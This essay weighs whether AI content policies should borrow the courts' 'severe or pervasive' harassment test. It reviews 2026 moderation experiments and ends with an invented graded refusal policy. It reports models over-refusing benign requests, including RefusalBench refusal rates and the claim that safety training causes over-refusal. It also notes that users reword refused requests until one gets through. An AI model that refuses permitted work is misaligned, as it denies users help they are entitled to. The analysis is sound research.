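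Existing oversight focuses on the written text of policies. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, once recommended publishing examples of banned slurs, and the company agreed. When the Board took an interest in whether a machine had removed a post, Facebook replied that this was irrelevant and that the Board should look at the outcome. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts and to handle complaints. But reasons like Gemini's would not help a user much. If a policy openly called for weighing the circumstances, users would at least know that context counts, though they would still have to guess how much.

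### Severity levels and strikes

Platforms and classifiers already have partial counterparts to both "severe" and "pervasive". Commercial classifiers such as Azure's grade the severity of each item. Facebook's policy puts dehumanising speech in the first of its two tiers, and calls for exclusion, insults and targeted cursing in the second. It protects refugees and migrants only from the most severe attacks, which is a higher threshold than it sets for religious or ethnic groups.

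Many platforms deal with repeated breaches by recording each one as a strike and increasing the penalty as strikes accumulate on an account. For example, a platform might issue a warning for the first strike, suspend the account for a week after the second and close it after the third, with each strike expiring after 90 days. Users can easily understand this system, and moderators do not have to decide whether someone's conduct as a whole has become abusive.

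A strike system punishes repeat offenders, but it counts only items that break the rules individually. A manager who sends a junior colleague forty courteous messages about her clothes would receive no strikes, because no single message is a breach. A court following *Morgan* would consider the messages together.

Strikes also add up conduct that may be unrelated. A user who insults three strangers in separate arguments has three strikes, and so does one who insults the same woman three times, although only the second has created anything like a hostile environment. An expiry date helps offenders who space out their breaches. Someone who commits a breach every 46 days reaches eight in a year but never has three strikes at once. Under *Morgan*, a court could consider all eight if they formed a single practice and the last was recent enough.

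A platform could give more points for worse breaches, say three for dehumanising speech and one for an insult. Severity and frequency would then offset each other, as they do in *Ellison*, but only among messages that each break a rule. A thousand messages that each fall just short of breaking a rule would still score nothing. To catch them, the platform would need a running total that included such messages.

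## Experiments on models applying rules, examples and graded criteria

In 2026 several groups of researchers tested how well models apply content policies when the instructions, the examples or the threshold change. Most used single posts or prompts rather than harassment that builds up over time.

### Written policy or past decisions

"Severe or pervasive" is vague, so lawyers learn what it means largely from decided cases. A developer could teach a model the same way, by showing it past decisions, or could give it a detailed written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) compares the two approaches. It models the first on common law, in which judges follow earlier rulings, and the second on civil law, in which judges apply a written code.

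Researchers collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. A quarter were random, a quarter were posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful, a quarter were unlabelled posts with similar content, and the rest came from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was safe, and a third settled disagreements. Models then judged the posts using either Bluesky's written policy of about 3,000 words or a set of examples made up of ten past decisions for each label and ten safe posts.

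The table shows results for the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Past decisions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
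| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Past decisions | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Past decisions | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Neither the written policy nor the examples clearly made these three models more accurate. Only 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so a single false alarm could explain the difference between Gemini's two scores. With examples, Gemma and GPT-5.6 found more of the harmful posts but also flagged more harmless ones. Other open models did worse with examples than with the written policy. Using examples cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6, because every query had to include many old posts and their pictures.

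The choice of examples made a large difference. The researchers tried random past decisions, the most typical ones for each label, and the ones most similar to the post under review. Lawyers look for similar precedents, but using them worked much worse than using typical examples because the models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude". This was probably because the similar precedents were all violations. The safe examples apparently came from organisations' accounts, which would rarely contain near misses. Someone who had read only cases that employees won would also find harassment too readily. To teach "severe or pervasive" through precedents, a developer would need cases that employees lost that are as close to the threshold as the ones they won.

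The precedents also contained mistakes. The researchers judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled harmful were safe. A model that follows such decisions will repeat some of the errors, much as courts do when they compare a new case with an earlier one that was too harsh.

When the models received only short definitions of the labels, they flagged far more posts than people did. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved how often they flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Explaining the policy's purpose also helped, but less consistently. A developer who only told a model to block "severe or pervasive" abuse might therefore get a much stricter filter than intended.

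Another system relies on precedents alone for the final decision. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built it for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and tested it on posts that set men and women against each other. It works in four steps:

1. A model condenses the post into a summary and its most suspicious phrases.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases.
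3. Each of these votes for its own risk level (safe, low, medium or high) if it is similar enough to the new post.
4. The level with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, a person decides.

Staff change the policy by relabeling the old cases, without retraining the model. Precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1% for the risk levels with the best results.

This is a promising way to move a threshold, but the voting ignores the order of the levels. If five precedents are rated low risk, four medium and four high, the post counts as low risk, although eight of the thirteen were more serious. Taking the median rating would give medium. The library also stores the reasons for each past decision, but they do not affect the vote. A judge uses reasons to decide whether a precedent applies, for example to explain why a football coach's smack is different on the field and in the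 office.

### Changing the criterion

Judges who apply the harassment test have to consider separately how bad each act was, how often it happened and whether the victim welcomed it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models can separate questions in this way. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to judge the same texts by three criteria:

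- **Appearance:** whether the text contains prominent offensive or sensitive language.
- **Intention:** whether the author supports or encourages harm.
- **Demonstration:** whether the text itself contains usable instructions or details for causing harm.

The four existing datasets had no separate labels for these criteria, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features and used fixed formulas to turn the scores into verdicts. Five people checked 200 texts. Their majority verdicts matched those from the formulas 82% of the time on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration.

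The models did worst on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, when intention and demonstration called for different verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy on ToxicChat's original labels | Both verdicts right when the two criteria differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 15% |

Random guessing would get both verdicts right 25% of the time. The models scored lower because they often gave the same verdict for both criteria. For example, asking how to kill a person and get away with it shows harmful intent but gives no instructions, yet Llama judged the question unsafe on both criteria. On the other three datasets, the models got both verdicts right in 22% to 53% of such cases. Label errors are unlikely to explain results this low, since about 82% of the label pairs should be correct if the human check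 is representative and the errors are independent.

A model asked how often a supervisor made a remark might similarly base its answer on how offensive the remark was. A developer could check for this by asking the model about severity and frequency separately, then changing only the number of remarks. The models also flagged too much mild, joking or quoted language under the appearance criterion, so they would be more likely to flag the petty remarks that courts tolerate.

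Models can nevertheless handle some legal distinctions well. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, such as when someone wears brand-new shoes in a flat that bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Earlier work found that models and people applied such rules in very similar ways.

### Several violations and changing rules

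A single message can be abusive in more than one way. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave more than 20 models 1,400 texts and asked them to name every rule each text broke. Of the texts, 980 broke at least one rule, and most of those broke several.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when the researchers pooled all the labels, but only 0.54 when they averaged the F1 scores for each category. The pooled score depends mostly on common violations such as insults (575 instances), while the average gives equal weight to rare ones such as attacks on disabled people (40). A model that detects an insult but misses that it also mocks a disability could underestimate how serious the message is, and would have trouble adding up harassment on several grounds.

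In a second task, the models judged 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for a news livestream, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. The esports rules allowed most insults but banned those based on gender, while the shopping rules banned all insults. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues think models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. If so, models would struggle to apply a standard that treats the same words differently in different settings.

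Part of that drop probably occurs because the esports rules prohibit less. Even if a model wrongly flags the same share of permitted texts, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms. The labels are also imperfect because they came from a vote among three language models, and people decided only when all three disagreed.

Showing six of the models two worked examples raised their average F1 on changing rules by 0.03, and by 0.07 under the coding forum's rules. The examples made almost no difference to how well the models found multiple violations.

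Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's category average on the first task from 0.57 to 0.47 and increased the time per answer from about 10 seconds to 70. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make models worse at following rules. However, reasoning raised the same model's F1 on changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65, while GLM-4.5 fell slightly from 0.57 to 0.55. These results do not justify turning reasoning off for a standard that requires weighing context.

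### Moving a threshold along a scale

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a graded harm threshold. They sorted 4,000 prompts and responses into five levels of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Their strict policy treated everything above benign as unsafe, while their loose policy treated only high and extreme content as unsafe. They then tested whether classifiers stayed accurate as the threshold moved.

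The classifiers' performance varied across policies, even after the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each one. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% between the strict policy and the loose one. GPT-5, which received written instructions for each policy, varied by more than 8%. This fits the earlier point that a classifier's confidence that content is unsafe differs from how bad the content is.

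But F1 also depends on how common unsafe content is. Half of the items were benign and the rest were spread evenly over the other four levels, so 50% were unsafe under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. A classifier that caught 85% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones under both policies would have an F1 of 0.87 under the strict policy and 0.79 under the loose one. This effect could explain a drop like GPT-5's, but probably not all of Qwen3Guard's.

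Ding and colleagues trained their own classifier, also called FlexGuard, to score severity from 0 to 100. A developer can then block everything that scores at least 20, 40 or 60, depending on the policy. They report that the classifier was more accurate and more stable than existing ones. This is good evidence that developers can train a model to grade severity, but the prompts were single messages, so the experiment does not test whether a model can judge pervasiveness.

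### The same word as abuse or solidarity

Some members of a group targeted by a slur use it among themselves to express pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), published in November, tested whether models can tell this reclaimed use from a derogatory one. The audit used 300 social media posts, 100 each with the n-word, a slur for gay men and a slur for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

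The audit compared four moderation systems with four fairly old general models, such as GPT-4o. The researchers measured agreement with the community's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all posts, the scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word nearly every system scored below zero. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of both uses.

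Neither moderation models nor general models were consistently better. Google's ShieldGemma beat the general model it was built from, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 and its general counterpart were almost tied. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every post containing reclaimed language as harmful.

General models had a clear advantage in the Bluesky experiment. On random posts, a general model had an F1 of 0.44, while a newer version of Llama Guard built from that model had 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. A classifier trained on one list of categories may be hard to adapt to another policy, let alone to a standard that depends on the situation.

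An important weakness of the slur audit is that annotators had to assume the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt did not tell the models this. A careful reader who didn't know who wrote a post could reasonably call some of the reclaimed uses derogatory. The audit also never changed the speaker. A better test would show a model the same post twice, attributed once to a member of the community and once to an outsider, and check whether the verdict changed for the right reason.

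A second prompt supplied the missing assumption and the definitions. It improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but reduced it for the other two general models. ShieldGemma's prompt instead added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, and its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so a developer who made this change might miss more real abuse.

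The definitions also changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became the most distinctive term in the models' reasons for calling uses of the n-word *derogatory*. A model given the *Harris* factors might similarly mention frequency and humiliation in every answer without weighing either.

Sometimes a model should answer that it needs more information. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize such cases, using 2,166 combinations of images and text, some of which nobody could judge without knowing the audience or purpose. Ten models had to say whether each case contained enough information to decide. The best model's F1, averaged over the two possible answers, was 64.5 out of 100. A chatbot that receives one side of a workplace quarrel also lacks information, but it can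 ask a question before deciding.

### When several verdicts are defensible

All of these experiments score models against an answer that the researchers treat as correct. That is unfair to a model if the policy permits more than one answer. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, both of whom work at Reddit, proposed a different measure in April. Their method gives a second model the post, the rules and a proposed decision, and asks whether the rules justify the decision. It sorts decisions into three groups: clearly justified, plausibly justified and indefensible. It also checks whether the rules could justify the opposite decision. This gives two measures:

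defensibility = (clearly justified + plausibly justified decisions) / all decisions

ambiguity = decisions whose opposite is also justifiable / all decisions

The paper applied the method to more than 193,000 of a model's decisions about Reddit posts. In a random sample of about 26,900 decisions, the model's F1 against the human moderators' decisions was only 45.7%, but 92.3% of its decisions were defensible. Among posts that the model approved but moderators had removed, about 80% of the approvals were defensible.

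The gap between 45.7% and 92.3% exaggerates the difference, because F1 does not count correct approvals of harmless posts. If moderators remove 50 of 1,000 posts, a model that approves everything has an F1 of zero for removals, but at least 95% of its decisions are probably defensible. Measuring defensibility also favours lenient models when the rules only list prohibitions, since any post that does not clearly violate a rule can be approved.

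A separate experiment on rule detail is more convincing. O'Herlihy and Català checked the same 37,286 decisions from one Reddit community against three versions of its rules. With only the rules' titles, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with full explanations, including examples and exceptions. Defensibility barely changed, from 97.4% to 98.1%. A developer who adopted "severe or pervasive" could use the same method to test which explanations reduce ambiguity.

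They also propose letting a model act automatically only in communities where at least 90% of its decisions are defensible and no more than 15% are ambiguous. This would have allowed automation of 78.6% of past decisions and cut the share of indefensible decisions from 5.66% to 2.72%. Human moderators would handle the rest.

Defensibility alone is too weak a test for a broad standard. Given 100 equally borderline jokes, half about men and half about women, a model could block every joke about men and allow every joke about women, and each decision would be defensible. The developer would also have to check that the model treated similar jokes alike. The auditor is also a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its judgements correlated at 0.66 with those of 121 people, but those people rated only 30 decisions.

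### The missing test on harassment cases

No published experiment appears to have asked language models whether the facts of real harassment cases meet the "severe or pervasive" test. A few studies are related. Patel and colleagues asked models how many inappropriate comments should lead to a report, without describing the comments. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) had models sort individual comments on GitHub, a site for programmers, into 12 categories. The best model misclassified more than 70% of the sexually harassing comments. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) covers how chatbots reply to insults, but not how they judge them.

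Research on online bullying is closer to the idea of pervasiveness. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey, notes that bullying may emerge over many interactions and that newer models can read a whole exchange at once. *SCCD* (2025) provides Chinese data in which each series of comments is graded low, medium or high in severity. But these grades do not show whether a model would agree with a court or jury about workplace harassment.

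Researchers could start by giving current models the same case facts, jury instruction and questions that lay raters received for the 80 cases in Tippett and Williams's study. Each model should judge every case several times in separate sessions. They could then compare four kinds of guidance: the jury instruction alone, the instruction with the *Harris* factors, the instruction with a balanced set of precedents, and a category list used only to check whether the facts include items such as slurs, threats or unwanted touching. They should compare the models' answers with the courts' decisions and the lay ratings separately, because the decisions and ratings differ so much.

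Memorisation could spoil this test, because court opinions are public and a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Changing names and places would help, but a model might still recognise unusual facts such as the pepper sauce. The researchers should add cases decided after each model's training data ends.

Editing the facts would reveal more than accuracy alone. Each edit should have a predictable effect.

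| Change to the facts | Expected effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|
| A remark occurs weekly instead of three times a year | The environment becomes more abusive, but one remark on its own stays equally severe |
| The harasser is a supervisor instead of a coworker | The rating usually rises |
| The harasser continues after a complaint | The rating rises |
| The employee never learns of some of the remarks | The rating falls |
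| The company is in a different city | No change |

If a model's rating hardly changed when the number of remarks rose from three to fifty, the model would be grading severity and ignoring pervasiveness, even if its verdicts closely matched those of the courts.

Eighty cases are enough to find large differences but not small ones. If a model were right on 75% of them, the margin of error would be roughly nine or ten percentage points. The edited cases would help because the researchers could compare each one with its original. The researchers should also recruit more raters, because with fifty, the typical error in the share who answer yes on an evenly split case would fall to about seven points, from about 17 in the original survey.

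A second experiment could compare two conversations. In one, a user asks a chatbot for ten mildly contemptuous messages to the same woman. In the other, the user asks for the same ten messages, each to a different stranger. Because the messages are identical, a filter that scores them separately, or adds up the scores, would treat both conversations alike. A model that accounted for pervasiveness would rate the first as more harmful.

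## Should AI policies adopt the test? The argument and a worked policy

Developers have to write content policies before anyone runs those experiments. The case for borrowing the courts' test has five premises:

1. Much harmful content is harmful because of its degree, repetition and context.
2. Category lists track degree, repetition and context badly.
3. The "severe or pervasive" test tracks them better.
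4. Language models can apply such a test well enough.
5. Developers can apply it accountably.

If all five premises are true, developers should use such a test for the content described in the first premise. The argument doesn't cover other content, and the test only has to work better than a list. A developer who accepts the first three premises but doubts the last two should keep the list, because even a crude list that works is better than a subtler test nobody can apply.

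### Content that is harmful by degree

Even people with a reason to define harassment narrowly seem to accept that degree and repetition matter. *The View from the Other Side* (2017) is an interview study of Kotaku in Action, a pro-GamerGate forum whose members had faced accusations of harassment. The members judged harassment by what a message said and how often someone sent such messages. Many complained that their opponents called mere criticism harassment, so they would probably set the threshold higher than their critics.

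But some of the content that worries developers most does not fit this description. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, one accurate answer may be enough for a disaster, and repeating it fifty times adds little. The word "severe" could cover the request, but the reasonable-person standard does not help judge it. A list of laboratory steps would not alarm an ordinary reader, and only a specialist could tell how dangerous it was.

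The number of requests can still matter if a user splits a dangerous procedure into twenty harmless-looking questions. The developer has to check whether the answers fit together into a working method, and one missing step may make the other nineteen useless. Insults add up differently because each one does some harm by itself.

This objection succeeds for weapons and for sexual content involving children. The first premise should therefore cover only content that harms people through the way it treats them, such as insults, humiliation and sexual pestering. That still covers a lot, and most of the developer policies Klyman compared have rules about it.

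### Whether a better list would do

Published lists of prohibited content often ignore how serious the conduct is and how often it happens. The harassment entry in *X-Guard* (2025), a multilingual moderation system, prohibits "rude or insulting comments" toward an individual. It sets no minimum severity or number of comments, so it covers both a mild insult to a friend and a year of abuse.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) used a prompt with six prohibitions drawn from Google's published harassment policy. They cover:

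- insults based on someone's intrinsic attributes, such as race or appearance
- shaming, deceiving or insulting minors
- revealing private information
- inciting others to harass or threaten people
- encouraging pile-ons
- linking people to dangerous conspiracy theories.

None of them covers one person who repeatedly writes to another. The prompt also contains only one comment, so the model could not detect repeated messages. Research has a similar gap. According to *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026), most studies of cyber-harassment only sort messages into harassing and not harassing, although most definitions of online harassment mention a hostile, degrading or offensive environment.

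A defender of lists could answer that these are poor lists, and that a developer could add an entry for repeated unwanted messages, an exception for fiction, and separate entries for mild and severe insults. Facebook spent years adding this kind of detail.

This objection shows that the choice is less stark than the second premise suggests. But the new entries need either numerical limits, which users can stay just below, or judgement. If an entry prohibits "repeated unwanted" messages, someone has to decide how many are too many, and the list now contains a standard. O'Herlihy and Català also warn that overly specific policies can create loopholes. A developer who keeps improving a list will probably end up with a graded test spread across many entries, which is harder to read than one stated openly.

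Anthropic moved in this direction in January 2026, when it replaced Claude's earlier constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a document that explains its reasons. The company wants models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules", according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Its announcement, *Claude's New Constitution*, concedes that specific rules and bright lines sometimes have advantages. Anthropic's choice is a judgement about how to train models and does not show that broad principles detect abuse more accurately.

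### How a chatbot's task differs from a court's

The legal test might still be a poor replacement for a list, because judges developed it for a different task. A court rules on past conduct and can hear from the victim, while a model usually decides in advance, often without information about who is asking or who will read the text. Its decision is in effect a policy for everyone who sends the same request.

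Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people ask for a cutting joke about a colleague. Of these, 950 will use it in good humour, with a benefit of 1 each, and 50 will use it to hurt someone, with a harm of 10 each. Helping everyone produces a net benefit of 450 (950 − 500), so the model should help. Now suppose 1,000 people ask for a message telling a former girlfriend that nobody will ever love her. If 600 of them send it, with a harm of 50 each, and the other 400 gain 1 each from writing it, helping produces a net loss of 29,600, so the model should refuse. A court could not reason like this, because it would be unjust to hold one man liable for what other men usually do, but a model can, because a refusal harms an innocent user much less than a judgment harms an innocent defendant.

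A developer should also drop Title VII's requirement that harassment be based on a protected trait, because a user can torment someone without attacking any group. But that requirement keeps many ordinary quarrels out of court. Without it, only the threshold would exclude them, so a policy that kept the courts' threshold would prohibit more than the law does. The policy could still treat an attack on a protected trait as more severe.

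A content policy also needs to consider the value of the speech, which *Harris* omits. *Certain Illusions About Speech* (McGowan, 2002) defends harassment law against free-speech critics and suggests how to do so. In one example, men at a shipyard post nude centrefolds around the workplace of the only woman welder. In another, the Museum of Modern Art exhibits enlarged *Playboy* centrefolds, and a guard objects to working in that gallery. McGowan would give the museum much more protection, because it exists to communicate ideas and the shipyard exists to build ships. People use the same chatbot for both kinds of purpose, sometimes in one conversation, so the model has to classify each request by its purpose.

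A developer can therefore borrow the way the test weighs severity against frequency from an outside observer's point of view. But the threshold should probably be lower, because refusing to write something is a much smaller burden than paying damages. With these changes, the third premise is plausible for abuse aimed at people.

The decided cases supply details that a drafter might miss, even though most sensible people would consider severity, repetition and context without reading *Harris*. For example, the cases show why conduct after a complaint is worse, why a supervisor's remark can be worse than a coworker's, and why several people's conduct toward one employee should be assessed together.

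### Whether models are good enough

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Models seem better at identifying aggravating facts than at setting a threshold, and they often confuse separate criteria. Nobody has tested them on the facts of harassment cases.

The result in *Empathy on Demand* (2026) looks much better, but its main studies used only six harassing comments, three chosen because they were mild and three because they were severe. Severity ratings from 604 people agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. A rater that could only tell mild comments from severe ones would also do well on a similar test, so the result is weak evidence of agreement on the comments in between, which are the ones that matter for a threshold.

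Supporters can reply that a model only has to be good enough compared with the alternatives. Judges and lay people disagreed about roughly half of Tippett and Williams's cases, and the legal system still functions. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because one model may repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations, while different judges make different mistakes.

A better reply is to have ordinary software count the messages, so that the model only has to rate each one and decide whether two messages concern the same person. The developer could also run the system silently at first, recording what it would have refused and having people check a sample. The evidence so far supports using models' severity ratings to trigger a question or a warning, but not letting a model decide by itself that a long series of mild messages has become abuse.

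### Appeals, reasons and precedent

An employee who loses in court can usually read the judge's reasons and appeal, and lawyers can cite the decision in later cases. A chatbot user whose request is refused may get only a stock sentence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

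Newer models give reasons more often, but Keydar and colleagues warn that these reasons only appear to explain the models' decisions. A stated reason may have had little to do with the decision. This is the most serious objection to the fifth premise, because users cannot effectively dispute a decision without knowing what caused it.

Courts do less well in practice than this contrast suggests. In *Freedom of Speech and Appellate Review in Workplace Harassment Cases*, Volokh argues that some environments are clearly hostile and some clearly are not, but in the broad area between them the result depends on which judge or jury hears the case. Appeals courts mostly defer to the original decision in that middle area, so an employer may not be able to learn where the line is, even from a long series of cases. Volokh wants appeals judges to decide for themselves whether the facts amount to a hostile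 environment, as they already do with libel and obscenity, so that each ruling would settle later cases like it.

A developer could build shared precedent more easily than the courts. A small panel could decide disputed refusals, publish anonymised versions with reasons, and add them to the examples that the model follows. Every copy of the model could apply the ruling after the next update, whereas a Third Circuit decision does not bind courts in other circuits. The published cases would give users a more reliable guide than the model's explanation, and an auditor could test whether the model followed them.

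Outside review has precedents too. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that restrict content to send their reasons to a public database, and it lets users take disputes to an out-of-court body, according to Keydar and colleagues. A developer could voluntarily offer something similar for suspended accounts, where the stakes are higher than in a single refusal.

Users can also probe a vague line in a way that litigants cannot, by rewording the same request and trying again. If a model refuses a borderline request 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). When O'Herlihy and Català looked for ways to fool their own auditing model, they found the weak spots in the same areas where the rules were ambiguous.

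Clear rules are no safer from probing, since users can misspell blocked words. A policy that considers the whole conversation can at least take earlier attempts into account. If a man has asked nine times for a cruel message to the same woman, the tenth request should look worse. The drawback is that honest users who rephrase a harmless request after a mistaken refusal also look persistent.

### Volokh's objection and over-refusal

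Volokh's main complaint about harassment law is that employers restrict lawful speech to avoid being sued. To use invented figures, suppose the office calendar in his example of the employer and the lawyer carries a 2% risk of a $100,000 claim. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $2,000 and gains the employer almost nothing. The vaguer the law, the more lawful speech carries this kind of risk.

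Volokh (2000), in *A Hostile Environment for Free Speech*, recalls that in 1998 employment experts warned companies that jokes about President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky could lead to lawsuits. But on his website, *Freedom of Speech vs. Workplace Harassment Law*, he accepts that harassment law "has done a lot of good", and he would keep its restrictions on conduct and on speech aimed at one person.

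In *Free Speech Versus Antidiscrimination*, Dorf (2025) traces this idea to a 1992 article by Volokh, who distinguished directed speech, aimed at a particular employee because of a trait such as race or sex, from undirected speech that an employee merely overhears or sees. Courts have not adopted the distinction. Dorf points out that if they did, they would have to answer difficult questions, such as whether a remark about a small group is directed at its members.

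McGowan tested Volokh's fears against more than 300 federal trial court rulings from January 1999 to November 2001. Few involved anything even remotely political, and none of those survived summary judgment. One court dismissed the claim of a car saleswoman whose dealership had held a weekend promotion with scantily clad women in a hot tub. McGowan also found that some of Volokh's examples were milder than they sounded. In one, about a coworker's picture of Ayatollah Khomeini, the employee had not sued for harassment.

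McGowan argues that the high threshold gives speech "breathing room", and that defamation law uses similarly contextual tests without stopping newspapers from publishing. This is a good defence of the courts, but it only partly answers Volokh, because an employer who simply takes down a calendar never ends up in court. McGowan accepts that some employers may go too far, but replies that this alone does not make the law unconstitutional. That reply is of little use to an AI developer who wants to know how much harmless text a policy will suppress.

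When Volokh asked what would happen if someone considered a pro-Trump symbol at work to be racial harassment, the law professor Noah Feldman gave a different reply, quoted on Reason magazine's website. He said that this argument "proves too much" because any harassment can be mixed with politics. A man who says Hillary Clinton should not be president because women should not work full-time has made a political statement, but he may also be helping to create a hostile environment. Feldman is right that a political message cannot excuse everything, and a claim to be writing a novel cannot either. But he also concedes that the law can reach political speech, which was Volokh's point.

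Several other replies depend on the workplace. Dorf reports that Richard Fallon relies on its special character, while Suzanne Sangree argues that equality outweighs free speech there. Deborah Epstein gives speech more weight than Sangree, but would still allow much more regulation at work than Volokh would. These arguments do not apply well to chatbots, which people also use at home to write satire and fiction that no colleague has to read. Volokh's objection is therefore stronger against an AI policy than against Title VII. His distinction between directed and undirected speech is also more useful for an AI policy, because it is often clear from a request whether the user wants a message to send to someone or a text for general readers.

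AI developers have incentives like those of Volokh's employer, because a cruel message written by a chatbot may become news, while its refusal to write a harmless joke will not. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models markedly over-refuse after safety training.

*RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refused prompts about biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time, though these figures come from only 12 prompts with five trials each. Framing greatly affected some models' refusal rates. Across benign and riskier prompts together, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time with the standard framing and 86.7% with another.

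A model trained on a strict list could make the same mistakes, so these results do not show that vague standards cause over-refusal. They fit a simpler explanation, that developers worry more about harmful answers than about mistaken refusals. Replacing a list with a graded test would not change that.

Developers have an important advantage over employers: they can measure what they suppress. Nobody knows how many lawful jokes employees kept to themselves in 1998, but a developer can send a model 1,000 requests that the policy allows and count the refusals. Developers can also change the incentives in training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model on harmless prompts both for giving useful answers and for not refusing. A developer that adopts a vague standard should do something similar and publish its refusal rate for permitted requests along with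 its failure rate for harmful ones.

### An illustrative policy

The following policy is an invented illustration. No developer uses it, and nobody has tested its numbers. It has three parts:

- **Fixed limits:** The model always refuses to write a credible threat of violence for use against a real person, to sexualise children, or to give meaningful help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people.
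- **A floor:** Trivial offences, with a severity below 2 out of 100, never count, however many there are.
- **A graded middle:** For other abusive content, the model calculates a score and responds accordingly.

The score is

severity × repetition × target × purpose.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Severity | From 0 to 100, according to how a reasonable person in the target's position would see one such message. An attack on a protected trait raises it. |
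| Repetition | The number of such messages the user has requested about the same real person in the past 30 days. It stays at 1 for fictional characters and for public figures' public conduct. |
| Target | 2 if the user has power over the person, or if the person has asked the user to stop. Otherwise 1. |
| Purpose | 0.25 if the conversation supports a purpose such as fiction, journalism or research. 2 if the user says the aim is to hurt someone. Otherwise 1. |

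Below 30, the model helps. From 30 up to 60, it asks what the text is for or offers a milder version. At 60 or above, it refuses. One message with a severity of 60 is enough for a refusal, and so are twelve with a severity of 5.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* grades refusals on a similar scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a shutdown that blocks even safe requests. The illustrative policy uses the first three steps (a full answer, a partial one and a plain refusal) and leaves out lectures and shutdowns. Each refusal still comes with a one-sentence reason so that the user can dispute it.

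The comparison uses two category lists. The strict list prohibits any rude or insulting comment about an individual, as X-Guard does. The narrow list contains the six prohibitions drawn from Google's policy. Both also prohibit threats, in an entry that resembles the one in *AEGIS* (2024), another moderation system. The *AEGIS* entry covers intentionally putting someone in fear of bodily injury.

| Request | Graded policy | Strict list | Narrow list |
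|---|---|---|---|
| One rude joke about a colleague who is always late | Help | Refuse | Help |
| Twenty such jokes about him over a week | Help with 5, caution for 6, refuse 9 | Refuse all | Help with all |
| One credible threat | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A novelist's abusive character | Help | Probably refuse | Refuse if he insults his wife's body |

A joke about lateness might have a severity of 5. The first one scores 5, so the model writes it. If the user keeps asking for more, the score reaches 30 at the sixth joke and 60 at the twelfth.

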